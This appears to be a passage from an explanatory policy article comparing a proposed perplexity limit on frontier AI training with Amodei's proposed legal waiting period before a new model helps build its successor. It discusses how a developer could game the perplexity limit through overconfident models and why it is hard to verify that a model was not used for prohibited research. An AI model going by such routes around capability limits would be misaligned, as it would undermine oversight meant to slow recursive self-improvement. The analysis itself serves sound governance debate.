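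Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with OpenAI's. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two companies use the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested that other developers might have to report bits per byte, which measures the score against the amount of text instead of the number of tokens.

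Counting bytes does not solve the problem of different data. A model trained on code resembling OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no more capable in general. An outside evaluator could hold a neutral set of texts and run the test itself, but the companies would still have to agree on which kinds of text to include.

A limit would also give developers close to it a reason to want higher perplexity, although they normally want it low. Stein-Perlman expects that a company could raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

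One way would be to make the model overconfident. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at each step. One model is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident, so its few mistakes are penalised heavily and its average loss is 0.69. Another is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, and its average loss is 0.50. Lower loss counts as more capable, so the less accurate model would reach a limit first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), which predates Pachocki's essay, makes the general point that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. An evaluator could correct for overconfidence before scoring, and Davidmanheim still thinks that perplexity is harder to game than most other measures.

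### Progress that perplexity misses

OpenAI's own figures show that a perplexity limit could allow a lot of progress. thezvi notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through post-training, which follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have built most of the reasoning models of the next three years without breaking the agreement.

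Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. His "other measurements" could account for this gain, but the choice of those measurements would then matter as much as the perplexity limit.

Perplexity captures some progress that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers it because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI's scores have also improved quickly since GPT-5.3, but Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects the shape of this curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its test data is small, and thezvi says the company may not have corrected for its own change of tokeniser after GPT-4.

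### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among his five principles for legislation. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

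Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and applies to models that advance the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the period starts when training ends, and that the company may use a model for security and safety research during that time if it has judged the model safe for internal use. Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

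The purpose is to give people time to study a new model before it speeds up research. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, likes the method but thinks the proposed periods are too short. He modelled the effect of applying a wait to every improvement in a model:

- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five.
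- A wait of 14 days would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks.

Lifland gives these estimates as the middle of wide ranges. They are also generous to the law Amodei proposes. Because the law covers only significantly stronger models, a developer could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

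In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### Two developers a month apart

Suppose A finishes training a model on 1 March and B finishes an equally strong one on 1 April. The table shows when each may start using its new model to improve the next one.

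| Rule | A may start | B may start | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1 March | 1 April | A by 31 days |
| 14 days for A only | 15 March | 1 April | A by 17 days |
| 60 days for A only | 30 April | 1 April | B by 29 days |
| 60 days for both | 30 April | 31 May | A by 31 days |
| 90 days for both | 30 May | 30 June | A by 31 days |
| No new model used before 30 April | 30 April | 30 April | Neither |

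Equal waiting periods preserve the gap between developers. The common date in the last row eliminates A's lead because B finishes training while A is waiting. A waiting period is therefore easier for the leading developer to accept than a common date, provided its rivals have to wait too.

If A waits alone, the loss can build up over several generations. If a 14-day wait in each generation delayed A by the full 14 days, its lead would fall from 31 days to 17, then to 3, and B would be 11 days ahead after the third. The actual loss is probably smaller because A's researchers can keep working with the previous model. But this cumulative loss explains why Anthropic might accept a 14-day wait alone and ask Congress for 60 to 90 days.

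A legal wait could still be one-sided if legislators worded it badly. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. Under a law with the same wording, A's model would have to wait, but B's model, which only equals A's, might not, so B could start on 1 April. To keep the waits equal, the law would have to cover any model above a fixed capability level, whoever reached it first.

### Where a limit and a wait differ

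| | Perplexity limit | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden activity | Training a base model past the limit | Using a new model to make later models more capable |
| Who must stop first | The developer with the lowest comparable score | The developer that first finishes a much stronger model |
| What others must observe | Scores of unreleased base models | When training ended and how staff used the model afterwards |
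| What ends the restraint | A safety milestone | The end of the period, unless an agency extends it |
| Effect on a one-month lead | Can erase it | Preserves it if everyone waits equally |

The leader loses more under a perplexity limit. If developer A reached the limit on 1 March and developer B on 1 April, and the milestone came in June, both would resume from the same perplexity and A would lose its one-month lead. With a limit of 0.70, OpenAI's model, at 0.76, would have 0.06 left to go, and Microsoft's MAI-2 Base would have about 0.12. Microsoft therefore has less to lose by supporting a limit. OpenAI would probably have to stop before Microsoft, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether OpenAI would stop before Anthropic.

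Supporters of a limit can reply that it would let rivals who join it catch up with the leader but not overtake it. If the limit covered only pretraining, the leader could also keep improving its products through post-training. In the two-developer game, this would raise the payoff from stopping alone, so each developer would need less confidence that the other will stop too. But developers could also use post-training to make their models more dangerous.

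Checking a limit requires little information from each company. Developers can measure a model's score throughout a training run, and an evaluator could repeat the test at agreed points. But the score reveals how strong a company is, a drawback Pachocki accepted in publishing OpenAI's figures. In some of the race models, close rivals who know each other's strength can also be tempted to cut back on safety.

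A waiting period is harder to check because the company has to show that nobody used the new model for prohibited research, and the line between prohibited and permitted research is unclear. For example, if a model finds a bug in the software that runs training, fixing it could help both safety and capability. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so such cases must come up often. The waiting period can also start too early if a company declares training finished and then keeps adjusting the model.

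Embedded evaluators could inspect records of how staff used a model, but a 14-day wait may end before they publish anything. Rivals would then learn whether Anthropic had waited only after the period ended. A longer period gives evaluators more time to find a breach while it can still be stopped.

The two rules also create different incentives for safety work. A developer stopped at a limit has a strong reason to reach the milestone, though the developers behind it may be happy to let the research take a while. A waiting period ends on schedule even if the developer learns nothing about the model, unless the agency steps in.

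### Who would write and enforce the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam argues that only the leading companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would write the rules and shut others out.

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers, so most small companies would be exempt. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a company that caught up would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Equal waits would also keep the leaders in their current order. The objection applies less to OpenAI's proposal, which would probably stop OpenAI before most of its rivals.

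Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. Those officials would have considerable discretion. An agency could extend the wait, and the government could block training or internal use that it considered an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

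### Developers outside the agreement

An American law would not directly slow developers in China. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay American companies by three and a half to five months in total. A delay that long would use up about half to three-quarters of a six-and-a-half-month American lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

Amodei's answer is to combine the rules with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei suggests.

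Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

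Stein-Perlman points out that a perplexity limit has another weakness against outsiders, because companies could keep discovering better training methods while staying within the limit. If a Chinese developer stole those methods, the companies might suddenly abandon the limit and use everything they had learned. He would rather cap the computing power spent on AI research, with waiting periods as his second choice. Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would let an agency set the thresholds.

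### Responses up to early December

*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that Sam Altman backed Pachocki's proposal and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft did so, but supporting transparency is a smaller step than agreeing to stop, and Suleyman's statement did not name a limit.

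Anthropic had not published comparable scores, and thezvi offers a possible legal reason. After its stock-market listing, Anthropic was in a quiet period, when companies restrict what they say to investors, until 14 December. Investors could also challenge how it calculated a score. Amodei's essay appeared during the same period, so the restrictions did not prevent Anthropic from discussing policy, but publishing a new measure of its own models could be legally riskier.

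Google DeepMind does not appear to have officially responded to either proposal. PYMNTS reports that DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy, but this may refer to earlier research rather than a company response.

By the time of Altman and Brockman's 30 November essay, both companies had supported some form of capability limit, but neither had proposed a numerical threshold for stopping. There is also no sign that OpenAI had adopted its own waiting period.
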